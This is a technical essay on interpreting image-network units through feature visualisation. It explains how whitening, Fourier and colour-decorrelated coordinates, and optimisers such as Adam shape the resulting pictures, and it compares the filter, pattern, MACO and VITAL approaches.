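The best step points along $M^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the gradient and the matrix $M$ defines the length of a step. If $M$ is the identity matrix, a step's length is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and the best step follows the gradient.

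Now let $M = C^{-1}$. This measures a change relative to how much the data vary in that direction, so a change of one standard deviation has a length of 1, whatever the direction. Statisticians call it the Mahalanobis distance. The best step is then

$$M^{-1}g = C\,C^{-1/2}w = C^{1/2}w$$

which is the mapped-back step. The result had to come out this way, because $\delta^{\top}C^{-1}\delta$ is the ordinary squared length of the same change in the whitened space. A circle around the whitened image corresponds to an ellipse around the display image, stretched along the directions in which photographs vary most.

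The table compares the three pictures as changes to the two display pixels. Each column gives the rise in activation for a step of length 1.

| Change to the display pixels | Rise per unit of ordinary length | Rise per unit of Mahalanobis length |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (1, 0) | 1.94 | 0.85 |
| Pixel gradient (1.94, −1.22) | 2.29 | 0.74 |
| Mapped-back step (0.85, 0.53) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a fixed amount of pixel contrast, the edge works more than twice as well as the blob. But photographs seldom contain such an edge, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and the blob works best when the comparison accounts for this. The dot falls between them in both columns. It would be the steepest direction only under $M = C^{-1/2}$, which is halfway between the two measures, and there is no obvious reason to choose it.

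The same choice arises with penalties and norm limits. Suppose the optimisation loop keeps the norm of an array fixed, as Erhan and colleagues did. If the array is $x$, the image that most activates a linear unit is the mean image plus a multiple of $C^{1/2}w$. If the array is $u - \mu$, it is the mean image plus a multiple of $C^{-1/2}w$. A reader would conclude from one image that the unit detects blobs and from the other that it detects edges, although the unit and the rule are the same.

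Adam uses yet another measure because it rescales each coordinate separately. With a step size of 0.01, its first step on the display pixels is (0.01, −0.01), an edge with both sides equally strong. On the whitened input, it changes only the first component, and the picture changes by about (0.0085, 0.0053). So Adam doesn't remove the difference between the spaces. It did cancel the gradient rescaling from channel normalisation, but only because channel normalisation doesn't mix pixels.

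Training a network involves the same algebra, with weights in place of pixels. In *Exploiting Invariance in Training Deep Neural Networks*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2022) distinguish between correcting the gradient and changing the coordinates. For a linear regression, Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that describes the inputs' correlations, and reaches the solution in one step. Plain gradient descent also gets there in one step if the inputs are white and the learning rate is 1. Likewise, in activation maximisation, one can either multiply the pixel gradient by $C$ at every step or optimise $x$ and map the result back. Under plain ascent, both methods give the same sequence of pictures.

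Neither is practical with the full matrix for a large image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so $C$ would have nearly 23 billion entries. Lucid's colour matrix and Fourier scaling approximate $C^{1/2}$ with less computation, the first accounting for correlations between colours and the second for correlations between positions.

### Filters and patterns

Researchers who study brain recordings have faced a similar problem when they train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart and then look at its weights to see where in the brain the difference lies. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that the weights can be badly misleading about this.

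In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, one sensor records a signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as large as the first's, even though it records none of the signal. In another example, two classes differ only in the first of two channels. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The optimal classifier reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because it uses that channel to cancel noise.

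They call such weights a filter, because they extract a quantity from the data. A pattern describes the opposite relationship, namely how strongly, and with what sign, each channel changes as the quantity changes. For a single linear unit with filter $f$ on the display image, the pattern is

$$p = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u, a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)} = \frac{C f}{f^{\top} C f}$$

Predicting each pixel from the activation with ordinary least squares gives the same $p$. In the classifier example, the formula turns the misleading weights (1, 2) into a pattern proportional to (1, 0), which correctly puts the class difference in the first channel.

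A linear unit on whitened input has the filter $f = C^{-1/2}w$ in display pixels, so the formula gives the pattern $p = C^{1/2}w/\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is again the mapped-back step up to scale. In the two-pixel example, both pixels and the activation have a variance of 1, so the entries of the pattern are also the activation's correlations with the pixels, 0.85 for the first and 0.53 for the second. Kessy and colleagues give the general form of this result, that the covariance between ZCA-whitened and original variables is $C^{1/2}$.

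Within the whitened space, filter and pattern are the same direction, because the covariance matrix there is the identity. The difficulty begins when someone displays the result as ordinary pixels. Each picture is then useful for a different purpose:

| Picture | What one can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Weights, $w$ | How much each whitened component contributes to the activation |
| Pixel gradient, $C^{-1/2}w$ | How the activation changes if someone alters one display pixel and leaves the others alone |
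| Mapped-back step, $C^{1/2}w$ | How the pixels usually differ from their means in images that activate the unit strongly |

In the example, the second pixel tends to be brighter than average in images that activate the unit strongly, but brightening it by 1 while holding the first pixel fixed lowers the activation by 1.22. The pattern is therefore the better picture for learning what the unit's activation usually indicates, and the gradient is better for predicting the effect of an edit.

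The formula for the pattern assumes that the data are a sum of fixed patterns, each multiplied by a varying strength, plus noise that is uncorrelated with those strengths. Haufe and colleagues prove that under this assumption each filter, or set of filters, has exactly one matching set of patterns. They also warn that the quality of the patterns depends on how well the filters divide the data. If a unit responds to an accidental mixture of two causes, its pattern will mix them too. For a unit deep in a network, the relationship between pixels and activation isn't linear, so a single pattern for all images may not describe any of them well.

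Neuroscientists routinely apply the correction. For example, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* takes classifiers trained on connections between brain regions and multiplies their weights by the input covariance matrix before interpreting the weights.

### Filters and basis functions

Bell and Sejnowski published all three kinds of picture side by side well before this debate in neuroimaging. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which treats each image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions. ICA assumes that the weights are statistically independent and looks for filters that recover them. If the basis functions are the columns of a matrix $A$ and the filters are the rows of a matrix $F$, then $F = A^{-1}$.

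One study trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels, cut from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes and whitened with ZCA. The filters' weights on the whitened patches are small, mostly oriented edge and line detectors. Multiplying the weights by the ZCA matrix gives the filters in ordinary pixels, which look like sharpened versions of the same shapes. The basis functions are spread over the whole patch and resemble edges that might appear in a real patch of that size.

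After training, the weight matrix on the whitened patches was close to a pure rotation, whose inverse is its transpose. Each basis function is therefore, up to scale, $C^{1/2}$ times the corresponding row of weights, so the three sets of pictures in Bell and Sejnowski show the weights, pixel gradients and mapped-back steps of the same units.

They describe a basis function as the pattern that best stimulates its own filter without stimulating any other. The condition that it stimulates no other filter is essential. Suppose the two-pixel example has another unit, with weights (0, 1). The blob (0.85, 0.53) gives the first unit a response of 1 and the second a response of 0. An edge with the same contrast gives the first unit a response of 2.29, but it also gives the second a response of −2.06. A basis function therefore depends on the other units in the set, whereas a unit's pattern depends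 only on its own filter and the data. The basis function and the pattern agree here because there are as many units as pixels and the units' outputs are uncorrelated. Neither condition holds in most layers of a modern network.

Olshausen and Field had earlier found basis functions that were compact and came in several sizes, unlike those of Bell and Sejnowski. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their own algorithm on Olshausen's images, which he had whitened and low-pass filtered, they also got compact basis functions in several sizes. They concluded that the preprocessing caused part of the difference between the two groups' results.

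### Patterns in deep networks

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, extended the distinction to networks with many layers. They divide a unit's input into a signal, which varies with the unit's output, and a distractor, which is the rest. In their two-pixel example, the signal points along (1, 0) and the distractor along (1, 1). The filter must ignore the distractor, so it is (1, −1). If the distractor pointed along (1, −1) instead, the filter would have to be (1, 1), and a picture of it would show a blob instead of an edge, even though the signal was the same.

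This is a problem for methods that trace an activation back to the pixels. Two popular ones, DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, differ from the plain gradient only in how they treat nonlinearities, so for a linear model both display the filter.

PatternNet, the method that Kindermans and colleagues propose, runs the usual backward pass but replaces each unit's weights with an estimate of its pattern. For a linear unit the estimate is the covariance formula that Haufe and colleagues used. Many units, however, have a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero. Such a unit only has to cancel the distractor when its sum is positive, so PatternNet estimates separate patterns for positive and negative sums. With $h$ for the unit's input and $y = w^{\top}h$ for its sum before the rectifier, the pattern for positive sums is

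$$p_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[h\,y] - \mathbb{E}_+[h]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^{\top}\mathbb{E}_+[h\,y] - w^{\top}\mathbb{E}_+[h]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over inputs with a positive sum and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all inputs.

Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Their first test concerned single units. If an estimate $S(h)$ captures the whole signal, then subtracting it from the input should leave nothing from which one could predict the unit's output. They scored each estimate by

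$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v \mathrm{corr}\big(w^{\top}h,\; v^{\top}(h - S(h))\big)$$

where $v$ is the best linear predictor from what remains. A higher score is better. They fitted the patterns on one half of the training images and the predictors on the other half, then measured the scores on 50,000 validation images.

In the first layer, estimates based on the weights removed some of the information, but in higher layers they were hardly better than random directions. Both kinds of learned pattern did much better throughout. They were about equally good in the convolutional layers, but in the final, fully connected layers the version with separate patterns for positive and negative sums was clearly best. This is good evidence that weights and patterns differ in a real network, but weaker evidence that the learned patterns are the right ones, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by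 optimising the same criterion they used to score them.

The second test was independent of that criterion. Kindermans and colleagues divided images into 9 × 9 pixel patches, ranked the patches by their estimated contribution to the predicted class, and replaced up to 100 with their mean colours, starting with the highest-ranked. A good ranking should make the network's confidence fall quickly. Using separate patterns for positive and negative sums gave the fastest fall by a large margin. The single linear pattern, which had scored well in the convolutional layers, did worse than the weights and beat only a random order. Correcting each unit with the linear formula therefore doesn't guarantee a better account of the whole network.

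They also compared pictures for six randomly chosen photographs and judged their own the crispest. This is the least convincing of the three tests, because a picture can look crisp by reproducing details of the photograph even if the network didn't use them.

### First-layer weights shown as colours

Whitening affects how one should read a figure in Miconi's *Hebbian Learning with Gradients* (2021). Miconi trained a three-layer convolutional network with Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together and needs no labels. The training images came from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels.

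Before an image reached the network, Miconi standardised it and multiplied it by a ZCA matrix computed from the whole training set, with a constant of 0.001 added to the eigenvalues. To show what the first layer had learned, he displayed the 5 × 5 weights of its 100 units directly as RGB pixels. He rescaled them to the range from 0 to 1 and used the same shade for a weight of zero in every picture. He explains the use of RGB by saying that the first layer takes its input directly from the RGB representation of the images. After whitening, the input still has three channels for each pixel, but their values are no longer amounts of red, green and blue.

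The display therefore shows the weights $w$, not the pixel gradient or the mapped-back step. Some of what it shows also holds for ordinary pixels. ZCA keeps each component as close as possible to its original pixel, so an edge should keep its position and orientation. Bell and Sejnowski's filters support this, because they were compact and mostly oriented in both spaces. The zero point is also reliable, because a zero weight has the same shade everywhere.

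Sharpness and colour don't carry over in the same way. Miconi found grey edge detectors, units that contrast two colours (such as cyan and red, or blue and orange), and flat fields of white, black, red, green and blue. The two-pixel example shows how such a colour can change if we treat its two numbers as the red and green values of a single pixel. A weight of (1, 0) looks red in the display. The pixel gradient is red minus green, and the mapped-back step is orange, because red and green usually rise together in photographs. Real colour correlations differ from 0.9 and also involve blue and the surrounding pixels, but the pixel gradient still exaggerates differences between colours and the mapped-back step still mutes them.

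Miconi's whitening matrix acts on all 3,072 numbers of the image, so each whitened value depends on pixels outside the 5 × 5 window. To convert his pictures to pixel gradients, one would have to place the unit's 75 weights at some position in an otherwise empty image, multiply by the full matrix, and display an area larger than 5 × 5. For a flat red field, the pixel gradient should be strongest around the edge of the window, since whitening suppresses large uniform areas.

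Miconi's learning rule gives the displayed weights a meaning of their own. It moves the winning unit's weights towards the current input, and Miconi then rescales them to length 1. Each picture is therefore roughly the average of the whitened patches to which that unit responded more strongly than its competitors. Undoing the whitening would bring it closer to an average of the original patches. For the second and third layers, Miconi combined the first-layer pictures in proportion to the connecting weights, a method he calls approximate because of the pooling between layers. Those pictures are also in whitened colours.

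Ye and colleagues' networks have this complication at every layer, because they whiten the input of each linear layer. To save computation, they multiply the weights, rather than the data, by the whitening matrix. A program that displays the stored weights therefore shows $w$ rather than the filter that acts on the incoming features, which is given by the multiplied weights.

### What the added constant does

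Miconi's whitening uses a constant of 0.001 to limit how much it amplifies noise. Whitening divides an image's component along each eigenvector by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, this turns slight sensor noise or rounding error into a large signal, and if $\lambda$ is exactly zero, the division is undefined. Adding a constant $\epsilon$ changes the divisor to $\sqrt{\lambda+\epsilon}$, so the amplification cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which is 31.6 for Miconi's value.

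| Eigenvalue | Amplification without the constant | With 0.001 added | Variance after whitening with 0.001 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 22.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 0.001 |

Directions with large eigenvalues are whitened, and those with very small ones nearly disappear. Because the smallest eigenvalues in photographs mostly belong to fine detail, the constant $\epsilon$ acts as a low-pass filter, which *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* also notes. In the same way, it limits noise in the pixel gradient $(C+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}w$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

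The exact inverse maps the step back to pixels by multiplying each direction by $\sqrt{\lambda+\epsilon}$. This does not amplify any direction with a small eigenvalue, but it lets more fine detail through than $\sqrt{\lambda}$ would. For an eigenvalue of 0.000001, the factor is 0.0316 instead of 0.001. The mapped-back step therefore no longer exactly matches the pattern, which is proportional to $C(C+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}w$ and is about a thousand times weaker in that direction. A researcher who sees faint graininess in a mapped-back picture can check whether it comes from $\epsilon$ by computing the pattern from the covariance between pixels and activation.

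The effect of 0.001 also depends on the units of the data. Miconi divided each image by its own standard deviation, so the average eigenvalue was a little under 1. For display values between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average eigenvalue would be about 0.06, so the same constant would be about 16 times larger relative to it and would suppress more. For values between 0 and 255, the constant would have almost no effect.

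Bell and Sejnowski doubted that one should treat weak, high-frequency components as noise. Sharp edges contain many of them, so a filter that removes them everywhere removes information about exactly where an edge lies.

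## Optimising in colour-decorrelated and Fourier coordinates

Few image networks take whitened inputs, but a researcher can still optimise in whitened coordinates with any of them. The researcher leaves the network and its preprocessing map $P$ unchanged, and builds the display image $u$ from image parameters $z$ that behave like whitened data. A given picture has the same activation in any coordinates, so the choice of coordinates only affects how the optimiser moves from one picture to the next, and therefore which picture it ends on.

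Lucid's version of this, which is also the default in Lucent, replaces pixels with Fourier coefficients and red, green and blue with three uncorrelated colour coordinates. Each Fourier coefficient is a complex number that describes a wave of one frequency, here the number of cycles that fit across the image. The coefficient's magnitude is the strength of the wave, and its phase determines where the crests fall.

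### From random coefficients to a picture

1. Draw random Fourier coefficients for each of the three colour coordinates. These are $z$. Torchelie's *Data Learning*, the documentation of a PyTorch library with a port of Lucid's code, gives a default standard deviation of 0.01. A 128 × 128 image needs 128 × 65 coefficients per colour coordinate, because the rest are mirror images of these.
2. Divide each coefficient by its frequency. The average level, which has a frequency of zero, gets the same scale as the slowest wave, since dividing by zero is impossible.
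3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform. The result is three arrays of 128 × 128 values, one for each colour coordinate.
4. Multiply the three values at each position by a 3 × 3 colour matrix to get red, green and blue.
5. Apply the sigmoid, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. The result is the display image $u$.

Details vary between implementations. *Feature visualisation* (2018), a blog post that explains the code, starts from coefficients ten times as large, adds the mean colour after applying the matrix, and keeps values valid with a hyperbolic tangent instead of a sigmoid.

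The scaling and the colour matrix together approximate $C^{1/2}$ without using the full matrix. Olah and colleagues explain why one scale per frequency is enough. If the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position, multiplying by $C$ is a convolution. A Fourier transform turns a convolution into a separate multiplication for each coefficient, so the coefficients are uncorrelated.

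They call the coefficients independent, which is too strong for photographs. At an edge, waves of many frequencies line up, so their phases are related even though the coefficients are uncorrelated. Whitening does not account for these phase relationships.

The division by frequency reflects another regularity of photographs, which is that the typical strength of a wave falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency. Dividing by frequency when converting $z$ to the picture means that a typical photograph has coefficients of about equal size in $z$.

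### The colour matrix and its square roots

A PyTorch port of Lucid, which has the same title as Olah and colleagues' article, *Feature Visualization*, contains the colour matrix as fixed numbers:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.26 & 0.09 & 0.02 \\ 0.27 & 0.00 & -0.05 \\ 0.27 & -0.09 & 0.03 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the red, green and blue channels, and each column is the colour change that one coordinate produces. The first column raises all three channels almost equally, so it changes brightness. The second raises red and lowers blue, which shifts the colour towards orange, or towards blue if the coordinate is negative. The third lowers green and slightly raises red and blue, which shifts the colour towards magenta, or towards green if the coordinate is negative.

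The columns have lengths of about 0.46, 0.13 and 0.06. The port divides the whole matrix by the largest length, so the brightness column has length 1 and the other two have lengths of 0.28 and 0.13. This changes the size of every step but not the balance between the colours.

Multiplying $M$ by its transpose gives the covariance of the colours. The correlation is 0.91 between red and green, 0.91 between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and blue. The standard deviations are 0.28, 0.27 and 0.29. They are larger than torchvision's constants, as one would expect if the matrix came from pooled pixels instead of an average over images.

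Olah and colleagues write that they used a Cholesky decomposition, which gives a triangular matrix, with zeros above the diagonal, but the $M$ in the code isn't triangular. It was probably computed with the singular value decomposition (SVD) instead. The port's name for it ends in "svd_sqrt", and its columns are nearly perpendicular to each other, as the columns of an SVD-based square root should be.

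Both methods produce a matrix $R$ with $RR^{\top} = C$, where $C$ is now the 3 × 3 colour covariance. As with whitening matrices, any rotation $Q$ gives another:

$$(RQ)(RQ)^{\top} = RQQ^{\top}R^{\top} = C$$

For the covariance that $M$ implies, the Cholesky version is

$$L \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.11 & 0 \\ 0.23 & 0.13 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its coordinates are different colours: a slightly warm grey, a cyan and a pure blue. Either matrix removes the correlations, so the article's description and the code are both valid, but they don't always give the same picture. If $h$ is the gradient with respect to the colour values just before the sigmoid, plain ascent on the colour coordinates changes those values by $\eta RR^{\top}h = \eta Ch$, which is the same for every square root. But Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so its result depends on which colours the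 coordinates represent.

The table shows the first step from a grey image for two invented linear units, one that depends only on the red channel and one only on the blue. The numbers are the changes in red, green and blue, relative to the largest change.

| Optimiser and matrix | Unit that reads red | Unit that reads blue |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent, either matrix | 1 : 0.91 : 0.82 | 0.77 : 0.87 : 1 |
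| Adam, matrix from the code | 1 : 0.59 : 0.57 | 0.49 : 0.56 : 1 |
| Adam, Cholesky matrix | 1 : 0.91 : 0.82 | 0.58 : 0.77 : 1 |

Under plain ascent, both units produce something close to grey, because the red, green and blue channels of a photograph are usually bright together. Adam with the code's matrix gives both units a clear colour. With the Cholesky matrix, the blue unit gets a clear colour but the red unit doesn't, only because red is the first channel. Someone who correctly follows the article's description could therefore get different colours from Lucid's.

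Decorrelating the colours without scaling them has no effect under plain gradient ascent. *Feature visualisation* shows how to find a colour matrix with principal component analysis on CIFAR-10, which returns directions of length 1. A matrix $R$ with only these directions as its columns is a rotation, so $RR^{\top}$ is the identity and every step is the same as in ordinary RGB. The muted colours of Lucid's pictures depend on the unequal lengths of the columns in its colour matrix.

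### Frequency scaling in a 128-pixel image

Along either axis of a 128-pixel image, the slowest wave has 1 cycle and the fastest has 64, so dividing by frequency makes their scales differ by a factor of 64. As in the one-pixel example, the scale $s$ of a coefficient enters twice under plain ascent. The step in the picture is therefore proportional to $s^2$, and the steps for these two waves differ by a factor of $64^2 = 4{,}096$.

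Adam cancels the rescaling of the gradient, so when the gradients are steady, the step in the picture is proportional to $s$. The table applies when the gradients for all the waves in the picture are equally large.

| Cycles across the image | Scale $s$ | Step in the picture, plain ascent | Step in the picture, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 1/16 |
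| 64 | 1/64 | 1/4,096 | 1/64 |

Diagonal waves reach about 91 cycles, so the extremes over the whole image are a little further apart.

These numbers apply to a decay power of 1, the default in Torchelie. The *Feature Visualization* port raises frequency to the power of 1.5 and limits the scale of the lowest-frequency waves. In a 128-pixel image, waves of 1 to 4 cycles all get the same scale, a wave of 16 cycles gets about 1/7 of that scale, and a wave of 64 cycles gets about 1/54. So a researcher who switches ports may see coarser or finer detail in pictures of the same unit.

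### Does preconditioning only save time?

Changing coordinates in this way is a form of preconditioning. Olah and colleagues compared three directions of steepest ascent for the same objective, each based on a different measure of step length. The first was the ordinary gradient, which uses ordinary length (L2). The second used the largest change to any single pixel (L-infinity), so the best step changes every pixel by the same amount and takes only the sign from the gradient. The third used length in the decorrelated space. All three directions raise the activation, but they looked very different. The decorrelated direction had fewer high frequencies than the ordinary gradient, and the L-infinity direction had more.

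The L-infinity result is relevant to running Adam on pixels, because Adam's first step is almost exactly an L-infinity step. It moves pixels with tiny, erratic gradients as far as pixels with large ones, which adds noise from the start. Adam works better with Fourier coordinates than with pixels, because it then equalises the step sizes of waves that $g$ has already scaled.

Olah and colleagues usually ran 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05 in colour-decorrelated Fourier coordinates, with random shifts, scalings and rotations. They thought the pictures looked much better than those optimised in pixel coordinates and also developed faster, but warned that the optimiser's settings make a fair comparison hard.

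They left open whether preconditioning merely speeds up the optimisation or also leads to different optima. Plain gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it might eventually reach the same optima. But preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regulariser turned off.

As long as $g$ can produce the same pictures, changing coordinates neither creates nor removes a maximum. It does change which starting points lead the optimiser to each maximum and how long it takes to get there. The difference in time alone can look like the effect of a regulariser.

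Suppose that an activation depends on the strengths of one slow wave and one fast wave, and is greatest when both are 1:

$$a = -\tfrac12(c_{\text{slow}}-1)^2 - \tfrac12(c_{\text{fast}}-1)^2$$

Plain gradient ascent directly on the two strengths, at a rate of 0.1, brings both to 99% of their best values within 50 steps. If $g$ scales the slow wave by 1 and the fast wave by 1/64, the slow wave still takes fewer than 50 steps, but the fast wave is at 6% of its best value after 2,560 steps and takes about 94,000 to reach 90%. Someone who stopped at 2,560 steps would see a smooth picture and might conclude that the unit responds most strongly to smooth pictures, although its optimum has as much of the fast wave as of the slow one.

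With Adam at 0.05, the fast wave in this example would need at least about 1,280 steps to arrive, so 2,560 steps might be enough. The delay explains less of the smoothness under Olah and colleagues' settings than it would under plain ascent. A deep network also has many maxima, so if the slow waves settle first, they may fix the layout of the picture, and later fine detail can only fill it in. I suspect both explanations are partly right, in proportions that differ between networks, but no published experiment has separated them without Adam's usual settings confounding the result.

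A penalty on $z$ moves the maxima. To draw a wave of 64 cycles as strongly as a wave of 1 cycle, the optimiser needs a coefficient 64 times as large, which makes a squared penalty 4,096 times as large. The *Feature Visualization* port does something similar but milder, shrinking every coefficient by 0.04% at each step, or by at most 18% over its 500 steps.

In Lucid's tutorial notebook, the objective for channel 2 of a layer in the middle of InceptionV1 reached 809 after 512 steps in plain pixels and 1,191 in decorrelated Fourier coordinates, which is 47% higher. This is weak evidence that the coordinates speed up optimisation, because there is only one run of each kind, with a random start and random transformations, and the notebook changes the spatial and colour coordinates together. For channel 476, removing the default transformations alone raised the objective much more, from 1,151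 to 2,420. A higher objective needn't mean a better picture, though, since leaving out the transformations usually gives more noise.

A better test would use several random starts, tune the step size for each set of coordinates, and change one thing at a time. Lucid and the PyTorch library visual make it easy to isolate changes because both have separate switches for the Fourier and colour steps. Using several starts matters because a run can fail altogether. In Lucent's guide, one channel without transformations gave a plain grey image until the start was made more random.

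### MACO's fixed magnitudes

Inverse-frequency scaling slows the growth of high frequencies but doesn't prevent it. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found this too weak for some recent networks. They used Olah and colleagues' coordinates to make ten pictures for each of the thousand classes of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, the pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. They didn't see this in older networks such as VGG.

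Fel and colleagues' alternative, MACO, writes each Fourier coefficient as $re^{i\varphi}$, with magnitude $r$ and phase $\varphi$. It sets every $r$ to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the optimiser change only the phases. This halves the number of image parameters and removes the need to choose a frequency scaling. They justify fixing the magnitudes with experiments on human vision, in which people recognised objects mainly by phase.

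Unlike preconditioning, MACO makes some images impossible to produce. Its fixed magnitudes determine an image's overall contrast and the average correlation between its pixels at every distance, so both are the same for every unit until a later step limits the pixel values. For example, MACO can't produce a regular grating, even for a unit that responds to nothing else, because a grating has nearly all its energy at one frequency and MACO's images must also contain the energy assigned to all the others. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

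They partly deal with this through a transparency map. The program already computes the gradient with respect to the picture as a step in computing the gradient with respect to the phases. Averaging these picture gradients over the run shows which regions affected the activation most, and the map can fade out the rest.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with Olah and colleagues' Fourier method and with pixel optimisation on three networks, using 500 class pictures per method. The first number in each cell is a distance from photographs of the same class, measured inside the network. The second is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the two sets of images as a whole using another network. Lower is better for both.

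| Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1,866; 247 | 1,920; 269 | 1,933; 346 |
| Fourier | 1,815; 250 | 1,817; 258 | 1,837; 318 |
| MACO | 1,473; 231 | 1,097; 242 | 1,248; 313 |

Fourier coordinates alone made little difference here, and pixel coordinates had a slightly better FID on FlexiViT. MACO was best throughout. Its pictures were also easier for six other classifiers to recognise. For ResNetV2, these classifiers named the right class for 82 to 97% of MACO's pictures and 20 to 64% of the Fourier ones.

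The fixed magnitudes explain only part of MACO's results, because MACO also uses different random transformations. It adds noise and enlarges crops that cover about a quarter of the image. When Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO on FlexiViT, taking away the crops raised the FID from 208 to 299, and taking away the noise as well raised it to 325. The Fourier method without transformations scored 313. Fixed magnitudes alone were therefore slightly worse than ordinary Fourier coordinates on FID, though slightly better on the distance inside the network. The full method's better FID came with lower activation, with a class score of 5.1 compared with 11.7 without the mask, crops and noise.

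The strongest evidence for MACO comes from a study with 174 people. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and guessed which copy would activate a class unit more. People who had seen MACO's pictures of the unit did significantly better than people who had seen the Fourier pictures, which gave no significant advantage over no pictures. So MACO's pictures helped people predict the network's behaviour, at least for output classes.

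### VITAL and the limits of a natural spectrum

Görgün and colleagues later ran a cleaner test of fixed magnitudes when evaluating VITAL. Their Fourier baseline used MACO's optimiser settings and transformations and differed only in leaving the magnitudes free.

VITAL takes its statistics of natural images from activations inside the network. For a class unit, it runs 50 photographs of the class through the network and records the activations of each channel in several layers. It sorts each channel's activations by size and averages the sorted lists over the photographs. It then changes the generated image until its sorted activations match these averages. A picture that repeats one dog's eye a hundred times would have too many high activations in some channels, so the method discourages such repetition without any rule about frequencies.

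For each method, the table gives the share of class pictures that the network classified correctly and the share that CLIP did.

| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3%, 6.7% | 29.4%, 12.9% | 99.9%, 66.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1%, 2.8% | 66.1%, 7.2% | 100.0%, 63.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5%, 4.9% | 9.2%, 9.3% | 99.9%, 58.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3%, 1.7% | 44.3%, 3.9% | 99.8%, 68.2% |
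| ViT-L-32 | 17.0%, 10.3% | 24.9%, 17.5% | 89.6%, 56.0% |

Fixing the magnitudes made four of the five networks more accurate at classifying their own pictures, and DenseNet121 less accurate. CLIP recognised more of MACO's pictures for all five networks, but still fewer than one in five. A natural spectrum evidently isn't enough to make a recognisable picture. Görgün and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to irrelevant features, which can raise the scores of other classes. ResNet50 classified MACO's picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place.

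Görgün and colleagues compared the activations of 90 units inside ResNet50 on generated pictures with those on the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The average difference was −0.81 for the Fourier baseline, −0.97 for MACO and 0.16 for VITAL. Fourier and MACO both try to maximise activation, but their pictures activated the units less on average than the photographs did, and MACO's constraint on magnitudes made the shortfall larger.

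Judging such pictures by eye is risky. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's pictures easier to read at 1,024 pixels than at 224, but at the larger size ResNet50's accuracy on them fell from 29.4% to 2.1% and CLIP's fell from 12.9% to 1.6%.

VITAL's scores also need careful interpretation, because the method copies statistics from photographs of the class, and pictures that resemble the class score higher on the tests. CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures for ViT-L-16 slightly more often than real photographs, 68.2% against 64.8%. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures also received better ratings, and participants' free descriptions were closer to the right class. But photographs of birds often contain grass, and matching all the activations would put grass in the picture even for a unit that detects beaks. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore weights each activation by its estimated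 relevance to the unit. When this weighting was applied to a class unit, a picture of an agaric mushroom lost its stem and kept mainly the cap. Görgün and colleagues describe this result as more faithful to the network and harder for people to interpret.

Zhou and colleagues' 2026 diffusion method goes further in the same direction, but it can add its own details, as Nguyen and colleagues' generator can.

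### What the coordinates draw without a network

To estimate what Lucid's coordinates contribute to the picture, one can imagine that the gradients are random numbers. Adam would then move all the coefficients in $z$ by similar amounts. After the division by frequency, each doubling of frequency would contribute about the same energy to the picture. Without the division, about three quarters of the energy would lie between 32 and 64 cycles, and the picture would look like television static. The colour matrix would make the brightness variation 3.6 times as strong as the orange–blue variation and 7.5 times as strong as the green–magenta variation. Together, the division and the colour matrix would produce soft, cloudy patches in muted colours even without a trained network.

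On Adam's first step, the strength of each added wave depends only on the coordinates. The real and imaginary parts of a coefficient both move by the step size, and the gradient determines only the sign of each move, so the added wave has one of four possible phases. The network gains influence over strength in later steps, which it never does in MACO. This happens because a coefficient whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less than one with a steady gradient.

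Soft shading and a natural palette are therefore poor evidence about a unit. Edges, eyes and the arrangement of parts are much better, because they require many waves to line up, and Lucid's coordinates don't cause that alignment.

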